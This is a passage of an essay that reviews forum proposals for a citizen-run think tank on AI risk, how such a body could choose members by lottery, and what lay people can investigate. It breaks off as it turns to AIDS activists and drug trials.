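# Proposals for a commons think tank in which ordinary citizens study AI risk

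## The proposals and the ideas behind them

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy questions and argues for particular answers. Its staff write reports, brief officials and journalists, and sometimes draft laws. Most think tanks are outside government, though some work within one or have ties to a political party, a business or the military. Their staff tend to be specialists, such as economists, lawyers and former civil servants.

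A commons think tank is a standing body, run by people without elite positions, that studies the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and informs the public about them. "Standing" means that the body continues from one question to the next, unlike a citizens' jury, which meets for a few days and disbands. "Commons" means that its results belong to everyone, so anyone can read, reuse and correct them, and no sponsor can withhold them. The term is only a description, and the proposals closest to it go by other names.

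The members would be non-experts, meaning people with no professional role in AI research, AI companies or AI policy. A nurse is a non-expert in this sense even if she knows far more than any programmer about how a hospital ward adopts new software. AI risks range in size from job loss and fraud to the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Members may have first-hand knowledge of some of these subjects, as a warehouse worker may of automation, but not of extinction. The proposals differ a good deal in which risks they address.

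A think tank made up of ordinary citizens also needs a different basis for its authority. Williamson (2011) identified quality, independence and transparency as the issues underlying a perceived crisis in political think tanks. A conventional think tank can defend the quality of a report by pointing to its researchers' credentials, but a lay body has none and must show its working instead. A lay body starts out more independent because its members do not earn their living from AI, though it still needs funding. The commons idea probably demands most in transparency. ICLR's *Think tank*, a glossary entry from the publisher of the English law reports, notes that a think tank may claim independence while having ties to a party, and that it need not publish its accounts or name its funders unless it registers as a company or charity. A body whose findings belong to everyone could hardly work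 that way, because readers could not judge who was behind the findings.

### The proposals

Most of the proposals appeared on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long argued about whether AI could wipe out humanity, or on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The writers are individuals or small volunteer groups, and they offer mostly plans, with few results. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual work, and to alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals people want it to.

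The closest forerunner is *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*, a LessWrong post by a 33-year-old physicist, engineer, startup founder and climate activist. A lecture, some reading and conversations in a local effective altruism group had persuaded the writer that AGI was a realistic possibility between 2030 and 2050, that it could well cause human extinction, and that even an aligned system might do so if someone gave it faulty goals or removed its safeguards. The writer thought stopping AGI development was the most sensible option, and had noticed that people outside AI found this reasonable while many in the field found it new.

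The work was modest and would take no special qualifications. Members would read up on the state of AI and AI safety, collect the main academic conclusions and present them well to policymakers and ordinary people, which is very nearly what a commons think tank would do. One reader suggested that such a watchdog could already help with current problems such as workplace automation. Another advised the writer to frame the effort as understanding AGI risk, to keep an open mind about how large the risk was, and to produce independent briefs on each AI project that covered likely benefits as well as harms. The writer agreed about the framing but thought that stakes this high would still justify an alarmist tone. The exchange was friendly, but it showed that the founders had reached a conclusion before studying the question, a problem that returns in the later proposals.

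*Fighting For Our Lives*, a February 2023 LessWrong post, called on ordinary people to organise and brainstorm. Its writer, who was not a programmer, argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe deserved humanity's every effort, and wanted to slow research that makes AI more capable and speed up alignment research. The main method was publicity. Supporters would help Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist best known for predicting that AGI will kill everyone, reach larger audiences. They would also approach prominent researchers and powerful people, look for better ways to convince the public, and recruit others who would do the same.

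The post also claimed that large groups, if they organise properly, can solve problems better than any individual. This is the part of the post closest to the idea of a think tank. The examples were users of the message board 4chan who tracked down criminals, readers who together worked out the ending of a Harry Potter fan fiction, and Foldit, a game in which amateurs solve protein structures. In each case, someone could tell fairly quickly whether an answer was right. Questions about AI risk mostly lack such a check, so the examples give the proposal less support than it needs.

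A reader of the post proposed a more promising task, a game in which players would build, one step at a time, the shortest credible route from the present day to an AI catastrophe. A checking team, or perhaps the crowd by vote, would try to show that a step was not feasible, and anyone could submit a worse scenario to replace the current one. The reader hoped the result might be clear enough to explain to anybody. This proposal offers a method of study with criticism built in, which the original post lacked.

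The Campaign for AI Safety was more conventional. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, ran a market research company and had changed his mind about AI only a couple of weeks earlier. In the launch post, *Campaign for AI Safety*, he said the members were himself and his wife, and asked for people who knew advertising, public relations, activism, politics, law or accounting. The campaign aimed to help the public understand the danger of extinction, because "Democracy does not work in darkness." Several readers asked him to consult people already in the field before he did anything large. By mid-2023 the campaign had found work that lay volunteers could do. *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* listed three government consultations that it planned to answer, in the United States, Britain and Australia, and two petitions under review at parliamentary offices. Answering a consultation takes reading and argument,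 though the campaign had already decided what position to argue for.

Other people wanted the established organisations to invite the public to take part. In 2023 they complained, roughly, that experts had warned of a possible end of the world and then given everyone else nothing to do about it except hours of study. They asked effective altruists, who had money and organisers, to pay for advertisements, flyers and marches.

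StakeOut.AI, a nonprofit, tried to do something similar. Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, founded it with Harry Luk and a third person, so its leaders were not all outsiders. It wanted to bring the stories of people AI had already harmed, such as artists and the targets of deepfake pornography, to the press, governments and the public. *Interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park* lists a scorecard on AI governance, an information session for Hollywood, open letters and suggestions for regulation among the organisation's milestones. Some effective altruists welcomed StakeOut.AI, but one reader of its announcement said they had no confidence in it and thought grassroots organising could backfire. It dissolved in late February 2024 because no grant-maker would fund it.

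Of the proposals, SynthNet gives lay ideas the most weight, at least on paper. It is a design for an online forum that would pay people for insights into reducing AI's harms. Its creators include among these harms loss of control, unequal power and the sense of uselessness that may follow losing a job. They argue that newcomers need little prior knowledge because the subject is new. They also argue that specialists have blind spots and no college course reliably produces original ideas, so the best way to gather such ideas is to ask as many people as possible. They would pay contributors because people with bills cannot otherwise spare the time.

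Under SynthNet's design, donors receive votes in proportion to their donations and spend those votes on posts they value. About 75% of the money goes to posters, in proportion to the votes their posts receive, and about 25% goes to running costs. To discourage people from buying votes for their own posts, the design caps each poster's reward at twice the cost of the votes on that poster's work.

The $2 cap does less to prevent cheating than it appears to. If all the money comes from donors who buy votes at one price, and they cast a share *c* of those votes, then each dollar's worth of cast votes earns 0.75/*c* dollars. When donors cast every vote, a person who votes for their own post gets back 75 cents on the dollar. When donors cast only half, the same person gets back $1.50, which is still below the cap. Cheating is therefore profitable whenever donors leave more than a quarter of the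 votes unused. Selling votes would also give the most influence to whoever paid most, although the forum is meant to give everyone a voice.

Besides these group projects, there is advice for worried individuals. Suggestions include reading, talking to friends, doing literature reviews, running existing safety tests on AI models, donating and joining protests. Some of the advice for "average" people has been aimed at the average reader of LessWrong, who is very different from the average citizen. The advice also leaves each person working alone, without the exchange of reasons that would make a group's judgement worth more than its members' separate opinions.

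### The argument they share

The proposals leave much of their reasoning implicit. Put together, they seem to rest on something like this:

1. Everyone bears the risks of AI.
2. A small number of people, mostly in AI companies, universities and governments, decide how to handle those risks.
3. People outside that circle notice things that people inside it miss.
4. An informed public can move governments, and governments can change what AI companies do.

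Conclusion: people outside the circle should organise to study AI risk and tell others what they find.

The first premise is easy to accept for extinction, but it needs adjusting for smaller harms, because some people bear far more of them than others. Transformer's spring 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) gives the examples of content moderators in Nairobi, women humiliated by deepfakes and graduates struggling to find work. These people are also the least likely to be found in the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who work on the dangers of advanced AI. A body that took the premise seriously would therefore have to seek them out.

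The second premise is well supported. Building the most advanced AI takes so much hardware, data and talent that only the wealthiest technology companies and their startup partners can compete, according to a TIME profile of two advocates of public participation. The safety community was also a small circle. According to Transformer, it "excluded the public by design", preferring private conversations with executives and policymakers. This was partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous AI. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide readership, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Even so, insularity was among the main complaints when a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes.

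Andrew Critch left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, around 2017 to return to academia. He goes further, accusing the AI safety community of systematically discounting both outsiders' opinions and their capacity to act. In his experience, taxi drivers and strangers at parties easily grasp the basic argument that things smarter than us can outsmart us. Critch suspects that because the community ignored such people and expected no sensible help from the rest of the world, it planned more drastic action of its own than it otherwise would have, up to using a powerful AI system to impose safety by force.

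Members of the community disputed this. Some replied that outsiders can recognise the danger, but the problem is that they have often responded by starting to build AI themselves. Another reply was that the basic case is simple but the answers to common objections are not, and that people also easily come to believe in alien visitors and winning lottery tickets. On this view, a half-understood argument can do damage because there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better. I think both sides can be right.

 

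Grasping that a danger exists is one ability and choosing a useful response is another, and Critch's conversations are evidence only of the first.

The third premise has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that people know things about their own work and lives that AI researchers do not, is hard to deny. SynthNet needs the strong version, that people without training will have new ideas about how to keep AI under control. SynthNet's example is a computer scientist who overlooks biological weapons for lack of interest in biology. A biologist could correct that oversight, so the example shows a need for other specialists more than for lay people. A commons think tank could rely on the weak version alone if it chose questions that people can help answer from their own work and lives.

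The fourth premise rests on a simple picture of politics, in which a legislator believes a convincing briefing on AI risk but does nothing because no voter has ever raised the matter with her and she would lose allies by acting. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. The same essay reports a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk (extinction or something comparable) last among its worries about AI. The people who turn up may therefore want something different from what the founders of these groups intended.

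Only the third premise, that outsiders notice something new, gives ordinary citizens a reason to do their own research. The other premises, that everyone bears the risk, a few people decide and voters can move governments, would justify a campaign.

### Early objections

The bluntest response to *Fighting For Our Lives* was that awareness is not a solution. One reader placed the idea "somewhere between an appeal to magic and a pyramid scheme", since people who learn of the danger have nothing to do except tell others. The writer replied that awareness was never meant to be the whole plan. Another reader more usefully distinguished awareness that explains a problem in enough detail to act on from awareness that amounts to telling everyone to panic. A study group partly addresses the first objection by giving recruits work to do, but a proposal for one still needs to specify who will use the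 findings.

A second worry is that newcomers would add low-quality comments. When one writer encouraged ordinary forum users to comment on AI safety research, another user objected that the forum did not need a batch of newcomers' comments. *AI safety undervalues founders* addresses the general form of this complaint, arguing that most smart people are outside the field and that forums can cope with weak contributions through moderation and karma, the reader votes that decide how visible a post is. That works where experienced readers do the voting. A think tank made up entirely of newcomers would have no experienced readers unless it brought in experts to check its work or trained some of its own members to do so.

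The objection that uncoordinated campaigns can do harm was clearest in the replies to Samoylov, where readers warned him of the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups could each launch a campaign and nine judge that it would backfire, the tenth and most optimistic group launches it anyway, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the campaign. One reader suggested that a campaign might win government money for alignment research, only for it to go to people who had relabelled their existing work. Another blamed the creation of OpenAI on Elon Musk's failure to talk to anyone first. A third corrected him with a record of a dinner where the founders had discussed the plan with several researchers, among them Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, which meant that the critics disliked the outcome even though consultation had taken place.

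Samoylov promised to consult others but kept his view that only the force of law would stop AI development. Supporters of public campaigns have added that outreach is already under way, so waiting for agreement leaves it to others. The curse is a weaker objection to study than to campaigning, since a group can correct a mistaken report more easily than it can undo a botched law. It still applies to study, though, because a convincing account of the shortest path to catastrophe could help someone who wanted to follow it.

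People also disagreed about the goal. A reader of *Fighting For Our Lives* argued that delaying AGI could make it more dangerous, because it would have more computing power and more robots to use when it arrived. Its writer admitted having no answer, but was unwilling to risk the Earth on the chance that a warning disaster would come first. That may be enough for a campaign, but a think tank would have to investigate the reader's argument and accept that the findings might go against its founders' views.

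Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), opposed creating a popular constituency for AI safety. He told Transformer he was worried that a movement that tries to address everybody's grievances will end up dropping existential risk, and that a badly run one could waste the field's two main assets, expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy regards this as a refusal to do politics. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* takes a gentler position and recommends talking to people as equals in unions, churches, town halls and discussion groups. Leicht's argument is strongest against groups that need large numbers. A study group of thirty people does not have to broaden its message to draw a crowd, although it gives up the political influence a crowd would bring.

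### Three models

These arguments concern three kinds of organisation that are easily confused. The members of a self-organised study group select themselves, set their own questions and publish their conclusions. *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks* comes closest to this model, and SynthNet is a looser version in which voting replaces discussion. A commons think tank is a study group that has become permanent and taken on the duty of informing others.

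A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people whom an institution brings together to hear evidence, exchange reasons and form a view on a public question. The institution normally chooses the topic, recruits the members and pays for the staff who run the sessions. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to work on how ordinary people can have a say in technologies such as AI. The AI Fringe was a set of events that accompanied the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its report has a chapter for a People's Panel on AI alongside those for academia, civil society and industry.

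A campaign group starts from a demand and looks for supporters. The Campaign for AI Safety and StakeOut.AI fit this description, as does most of *Fighting For Our Lives*. Any research such groups do is meant to support a position they already hold, and a member who came to doubt that position would probably leave.

Evidence about one model applies only partly to another. A successful citizens' panel shows what lay people can do when organisers choose a balanced membership, find expert speakers and pay for the room, but not that volunteers meeting on weekday evenings could do the same without that support. Campaign groups are better evidence on whether people without elite positions can start and sustain an organisation, and StakeOut.AI's short life is a discouraging example. However, these groups reveal little about how well lay members judge hard questions. The forum proposals for self-organised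 study groups, the model closest to a commons think tank, contain designs and arguments but no record of findings.

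## Choosing who takes part

A group that wants to study AI risk can accept anyone who asks to join, invite people through unions, churches, patients' associations and other community groups, or draw names by lottery, which political theorists call sortition. Most of the forum proposals assumed open membership because posting is free.

| | Open membership | Invitation through community groups | Sortition |
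|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost none | Time spent building contacts | Thousands of letters, plus pay |
| Diversity | Favours the educated, the keen and people with free time | Can reach particular groups, though often only their leaders | Close to the population on whatever traits the organisers set quotas for |
| Commitment | Members may stay for years or leave at any time | Depends on the tie to the inviting group | A few days or weekends, with some dropouts before the start |
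| Right to speak for others | None beyond its own members | Only for groups that agree to it | A limited claim to resemble the public |

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from panels run by governments or professional organisers. One important exception is a private panel in Austria, but it had far more money than any volunteer group could expect.

### Who volunteers

Letting anyone join does not bring in a cross-section of the public. According to *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, people with lower social and economic status, fewer skills, less spare time and less interest in politics are less likely to attend assemblies. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* describes the same pattern in Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which had no quotas or reserved seats. Its members tended to have white-collar jobs and more schooling, as elected politicians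 do.

Random invitations weaken this self-selection but do not remove it, because people still decide whether to reply. In January 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn launched the Good Council for Redistribution, the private Austrian panel. Her team invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents to debate the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her inheritance. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, found that university graduates were 2.3 times as common among the people who registered as in the Austrian population, while people with only compulsory schooling were 0.38 times as common.

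The volunteers also held different opinions from other residents. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed volunteers who did not get a seat and a sample of about 1,000 residents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the volunteers averaged 0.50 for political activity and the residents 0.35. For support of wealth and inheritance taxes, the averages were 0.93 and 0.76. The surveyed volunteers had also agreed to take part in research, so they may have been keener than the rest. The organisers used a quota to give 12 of the 50 seats to people who thought Austria's distribution of wealth was fair, but the panel still favoured such taxes more than the public did.

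A panel on AI would probably have the same trouble. People who already fear AI, or who enjoy using it, have more reason to answer the letter than people who never think about it. Organisers could ask about these attitudes on the registration form and set quotas for the answers, but this would miss other differences. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports another Austrian experiment, in which participants recruited by standard invitations differed from the population in how far they believed they controlled what happened to them, a difference that quotas for age and education do not correct.

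Invitations through organisations can also leave out ordinary people. Rasky (2022), in *Workshopping AI*, studied ten workshops on AI and society that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research held with government funding between March 2019 and January 2020. Each had about 25 participants, and the subjects included health care, elections, children and Indigenous communities. The institute called the workshops inclusive and diverse, but Rasky found that their leaders had recruited academics, civil servants, activists and other people with standing from their own professional networks, and not ordinary users of AI.

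Rasky worked from the institute's published reports and briefs, which contain little about individual participants, and so may have missed a few lay people. Many of those invited knew little about AI, and some would count as non-experts in the sense used here, but they were all influential. A think tank that asks a union or a church to send somebody should expect to get influential people too, because such organisations tend to send their officers. It could instead ask them to draw a name from the membership list.

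### The two-stage lottery

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the two-stage lottery that most citizens' assemblies use. Organisers first send thousands of letters to people chosen at random, and typically 2 to 5% of recipients volunteer. They then draw the panel by lot from these volunteers, under quotas that keep it close to the population in age, gender, education and other traits.

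Suppose 10,000 letters bring in 300 volunteers for 30 seats. Graduates are 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, so the pool contains 180 graduates and 120 others. A simple draw would give each volunteer a 10% chance and fill about 18 seats with graduates, twice their share of the population. A quota that matches the population would give 9 seats to graduates and 21 to everyone else. A graduate's chance would then be 9/180, or 5%, and a non-graduate's would be 21/120, or 17.5%.

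The quota gives graduates and non-graduates who were sent a letter the same average chance of being chosen, even though it looks unfair to graduates. About 3,000 letters went to graduates, who get 9 places, and about 7,000 went to other people, who get 21, so the chance is 0.3% for both groups. The quota therefore offsets graduates' greater readiness to reply, but it cannot correct for any differences between the 120 non-graduates who replied and the 6,880 who did not.

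With several quotas the draw becomes much harder, and the ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues examined used between four and eight categories each. Suppose the organisers in the example add a quota for city dwellers, who are 40% of the population but 70% of the volunteers. The panel now needs 9 graduates and 12 city dwellers. Both of the methods in this table meet those quotas:

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Seats, careless method | Chance | Average seats, fairest method | Chance |
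|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City graduates | 150 | 0 | 0% | 7.5 | 5% |
| Rural graduates | 30 | 9 | 30% | 1.5 | 5% |
| City non-graduates | 60 | 12 | 20% | 4.5 | 7.5% |
| Rural non-graduates | 60 | 9 | 15% | 16.5 | 27.5% |

The careless method shuts out half the pool while meeting every quota. Older software came close to this in practice. It filled the seats one at a time, choosing each member from those who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later, without controlling each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues found that in nine of the ten panels it gave some volunteers almost no chance. One panel, much like the example, had 321 volunteers for 30 seats. Their average chance was 9.3%, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%.

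Selection algorithms therefore try to raise the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected. One reason is equality, since political theorists see an equal chance of serving as one of the main attractions of a lottery. The other is that the volunteers with the lowest chances are those with many over-represented traits, so a method that neglects them keeps the same kinds of people, and their views, out of one panel after another.

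Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, first lists panels that meet every quota. It then assigns each panel a probability, making the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel using those probabilities. In the table, the fairest method gives equal probability to panels with 7 and with 8 city graduates, so the average is 7.5. No method could raise the lowest chance above 5%, because 180 graduates are competing for 9 seats. On the real panel with 321 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from 0.03% or less to 4.7%.

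The software is free to use on the website Panelot, and the slowest of the ten panels took 67 minutes on a laptop. Organisers can also hold the last step in public, which would help a lay body show how it chose its members. For a panel in Michigan, organisers listed 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines to pick one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

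Raising the lowest chance can reward people for lying about who they are. In the table, a city graduate who pretended to be a rural non-graduate would improve their chance from 5% to 27.5%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses a rival aim, making the highest chance as low as possible. In the example, that would lower the highest chance to 20%, but city graduates' chance would fall to 2%.

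de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, raise a different problem. LEXIMIN usually spreads its probability over only a few panels, so two volunteers may almost always serve together or almost never. Their alternative picks at random from every panel that meets the quotas. It amounts to drawing 30 names, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw passes, with mathematical shortcuts because the literal procedure would take far too long. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and tended to produce panels with more varied combinations of traits, although individual chances were less equal than under LEXIMIN. It is also easier to explain to a sceptical neighbour, which may matter more to a volunteer group.

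### Dropouts

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some of the people selected never arrive. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines dropout rates in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Organisers often set quotas for these same groups.

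Organisers commonly keep alternates on standby, and some select an entire duplicate panel. To choose alternates, Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each panellist is to drop out, then simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts. For each set, they calculate how well the available alternates could restore the quotas, and they pick the group of alternates with the smallest average shortfall.

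In simulations where the estimated dropout probabilities were exactly right, selecting half as many alternates as panellists worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool after people had dropped out. A panel of 30 would need 15 alternates under this method instead of a duplicate panel of 30. When tested on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, the full method did best in one. In the other two, one of which lost only one person, a simpler version that treats everyone as equally likely to drop out did better, probably because the estimates were poor. A new group has no dropout records on which to base estimates, so the simpler version is the realistic choice. In the simulations, it still clearly beat practitioners' rules of thumb.

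Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, note that this method often selects particular volunteers with certainty, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. It also assumes that people drop out independently, whereas bad weather or a lost email may make several drop out at once. Their algorithm selects a panel that can withstand dropouts without alternates, and lets organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer. Tests on real data suggested that planning for dropouts much worse than estimated tends to do more harm than planning for too few.

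### Pay, childcare, language and timing

The Good Council paid its members €1,200 a weekend, whereas Austria's government-run Climate Council had paid €100. Of the people who received the Good Council's letter, 14.2% registered, while Haselmayer would have expected about 5%. Pay cannot explain the whole difference, because the project was also in the news around the world and offered the chance to give away a fortune.

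Haselmayer's survey of motives gives a better idea of whom the money attracted. Only 8% of unemployed respondents said that pay did not matter at all, compared with 22% of those in work and 34% of pensioners. Pay also mattered more to people with little interest in politics. But everyone in the survey had already volunteered, so it cannot show how many would have stayed away if the pay had been €100. The pool of volunteers was still badly skewed by education and income, but the high response supplied enough people to fill the quotas. For the 12 seats set aside for people with only compulsory schooling, there were 126 volunteers.

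The council also provided interpreters, childcare at the venue and at home, and a companion for a disabled member. It replaced only two of its 50 original members over six weekends, and one of those two left before the start. That is a very good record, but because the council offered all its support at once, nobody can tell which parts kept people coming. Childcare and transport are plausible candidates, since Assos and colleagues list failed childcare, illness, late calls to work and travel problems among the likely causes of dropping out.

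Many people seem to refuse because of timing. Haselmayer cites interviews with Belgians who had not taken up an invitation to a panel, and their main reasons were personal, such as a clash of dates or a wish to keep their free time. Many also doubted that the panel would have any effect, and a body without a mandate can expect to hear this objection often. A volunteer group could offer a choice of dates and hold the first meeting soon after selection, both of which cost little.

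Other cheap inducements may not work. *How Not to Increase Participation in Local Government* reports a randomised survey experiment on joining local committees. Promising social recognition had no effect, and offering training made people less willing to take part. If that holds for AI, an invitation offering to teach people about the technology could put off the people the group most wants.

### What a self-funded group could afford

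The cheapest design is open membership, with a public list of members and their jobs, education and prior views on AI. Spada and Peixoto (2025) note in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that town halls draw their legitimacy from being open to everyone. An open group can claim legitimacy on the same basis. It can report what its members concluded and why, but it has no basis for saying what the public thinks.

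A group with some contacts could add seats for people usually left out of AI discussions, such as warehouse workers or carers. Spada and Peixoto recommend this kind of targeting over claiming to represent everybody. The group could then say that it had heard from people in a particular situation, but not that five care workers speak for all care workers unless their colleagues had agreed.

The most promising design is probably an open membership that keeps up with the subject, prepares the material, and occasionally commissions a small panel, chosen by lottery, to judge a single question over a weekend or two. This suits a standing body because people who accept a lottery invitation will give up a few weekends but seldom several years.

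One of the panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied filled 24 seats from only 70 volunteers. At a 3% response rate, recruiting that many volunteers would take about 2,300 letters. But if the volunteers were as skewed as the Good Council's, a pool of 70 would include about six people with only compulsory schooling. The quota would require about six, so all of them would have to serve and there would be no alternates. A pool of 200 would include about 18 but would require some 6,700 letters. Fees for a panel of 24 over two weekends would come to €4,800 at the Climate Council's rate and €57,600 at the Good Council's.

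Organisers may find it harder to get people's names than to pay for postage. The Good Council needed permission from Austria's interior ministry to use the national register of residents. German municipalities keep their own registers, so organisers there must first decide which towns to write to. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for making that choice. French organisers have called random telephone numbers. A group that cannot do any of this could apply quotas to its own list of sign-ups. That would cheaply correct the balance of age and education, but everyone on the list would already have been interested enough to find the group.

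Even a well-run lottery produces a panel that only roughly represents public opinion. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of the population favours a policy, a random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. For 24 people it is about 20 points, so support on the panel could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80% before discussion begins. Discussion adds further uncertainty, since a second panel with the same make-up might reach a different answer.

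Some practitioners respond by requiring 80% support for any recommendation, as one of them explains in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with Spada and Peixoto. This rule helps guard against panels that are lopsided by chance. If the public were evenly split, a random panel of 30 would have 24 or more people on one particular side only about once in 1,400 draws. But the rule doesn't correct for differences between people who answer invitation letters and people who don't, and Spada and Peixoto conclude that it leaves the main problem unsolved.

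One suggested defence of panels chosen by lottery is that an organised minority would find it hard to take them over. That argument fits a commons think tank well, because its open membership is likely to include many people who were convinced before they joined that AI is dangerous, or that it is not. A panel that those members did not pick can check their conclusions. The panel could report that 24 residents, invited at random and matched to the population on named traits, reached a certain view after hearing certain evidence. It should also give the response rate.

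## What non-experts can usefully study

Once a group has its members, it has to choose questions they can answer. Non-experts have something different to offer on each kind of question. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to draft the letters that patients take home. Someone worried about this could ask how often the system gets a drug dose wrong (a technical fact), whether doctors will still check the letters in five years (a forecast), how many errors would be acceptable in exchange for sending patients home sooner (a value judgement), or how the mistakes have already affected people on one ward (local experience).

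### Four kinds of question

A lay group must rely on specialists for most technical facts. It cannot work out whether an AI model would resist being switched off, and it would waste months trying. Its members can check whether a company's published tests cover the uses it advertises, ask researchers why they disagree, and run simple tests on publicly available AI products. They need a specialist to review their results, and they should record the date of each test, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

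A lay group probably contributes least to forecasting, unless it trains in forecasting methods. It can still set out the assumptions behind each expert forecast and identify which ones experts dispute.

Specialists lose most of their advantage on value judgements. An engineer may estimate that a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but cannot settle by engineering alone whether that risk is acceptable or who should bear it. The group still depends on the engineer for the estimate. If engineers disagree, the group has to say what it would accept under each estimate.

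Residents, workers or patients are the main source of information about local experience. Corburn's *Bringing Local Knowledge into Environmental Decision Making* describes local knowledge as knowledge whose credibility does not come from professional methods. Specialists can still help check whether a set of stories amounts to a pattern.

One scheme for citizens' assemblies on AI divides the work by task rather than by question. Assemblies would say in advance what society values and how much risk it will bear, and would judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because assemblies work slowly, lack the knowledge and might have to see information that is dangerous to share. Officials would handle emergencies, within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand.

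The scheme would only partly work if a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly froze several thousand accounts. It would help in the emergency itself, since citizens could have ruled earlier that nobody should lose access to their wages for more than a day. It fits the diagnosis less well, because customers know before the engineers do that something is wrong. By comparing notes, they may discover that most of them had recently moved house, which would help the engineers find the fault. An assembly also can't judge the bank's conduct until it learns what the bank knew and when, so whoever writes the technical account has considerable influence over the verdict. The worry about speed also matters less for a standing body, which can spend months on an incident after it is over.

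The scheme therefore seems too quick to leave all technical facts to specialists. In three well-documented cases, laypeople helped to establish such facts.

### The Woburn wells

East Woburn is an industrial district north of Boston. The city of Woburn drilled wells G (1964) and H (1968) there, and residents complained almost immediately about the water's smell and taste. Anne Anderson, whose son Jimmy had leukaemia, suspected that the water had caused it. *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer* (Kennedy, 1989) recounts that most people dismissed her as a distraught mother, and that officials repeatedly tested the water and declared it safe. In 1976 one official got high solvent readings from both wells while trying out a new instrument. He assumed the readings were wrong and used them to calibrate the device.

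Officials tested the wells in May 1979 because someone had dumped barrels nearby. They found industrial solvents that had come from somewhere other than the barrels, and the wells closed within days. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health later confirmed the cluster, counting 12 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979 where it would have expected 5.3.

By then, residents had formed a group, For a Cleaner Environment (FACE), which worked with biostatisticians at Harvard. The statisticians estimated how much water from the two wells had reached each district each year, and 235 volunteers interviewed households about pregnancies and childhood illnesses. In February 1984, the researchers told more than 200 townspeople that they had linked the higher health risks to the water, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Tainted Water Linked to Cancer*. The sociologist Phil Brown coined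 the term "popular epidemiology" for such work. His *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) defines it as a process in which laypeople gather data and "direct and marshal the knowledge and resources of experts" to understand a disease and remove its causes.

Using volunteers saved money but exposed the survey to criticism. Six of the interviewers came from the families of children with leukaemia, and some of them were involved in lawsuits over the water. MacMahon (1986), in *Comment*, wondered why the researchers had accepted them. Leaving out their interviews made almost no difference, but MacMahon found this unsurprising because they were only six of the 235 interviewers. FACE members had also helped to train the other interviewers, and respondents knew which part of town they lived in. He also argued that the researchers could have tested several hundred categories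 of birth defect, so a few apparent links to the water would have turned up by chance.

The leukaemia analysis had a different weakness, its small numbers. On one measure, there was about a 6% chance of seeing a link this strong if the water had no effect. Ross Prentice calculated in a companion comment that removing a single child from the analysis raised that chance to 42%.

A later state investigation, *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002), reported 21 cases by 1986, against 5.52 expected, which confirmed the cluster the residents had identified. It compared 19 of the children with 37 others. Leukaemia was more likely where the mother could have received more of the contaminated water during pregnancy, so the residents may also have been right about the water. But the estimates were very imprecise, and exposure after birth showed no link to the disease.

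Most suspected cancer clusters are not confirmed when investigated. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations of 567 suspected increases in cancer. Investigators confirmed 72 of the increases (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for one. A think tank that collects reports of harm from AI should expect many false alarms too.

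Woburn's residents succeeded as far as they did because they knew which children were ill and had a strong reason to keep asking. They also relied on national cancer figures, which they could not have compiled themselves. The state used those figures to estimate that about five cases were expected, and only that comparison showed that twelve was unusual. For most harms from AI, nobody knows the normal number. If twelve people in a town lose money to scammers using cloned voices, the town cannot easily tell whether that is unusual.

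### AIDS activists and drug trials

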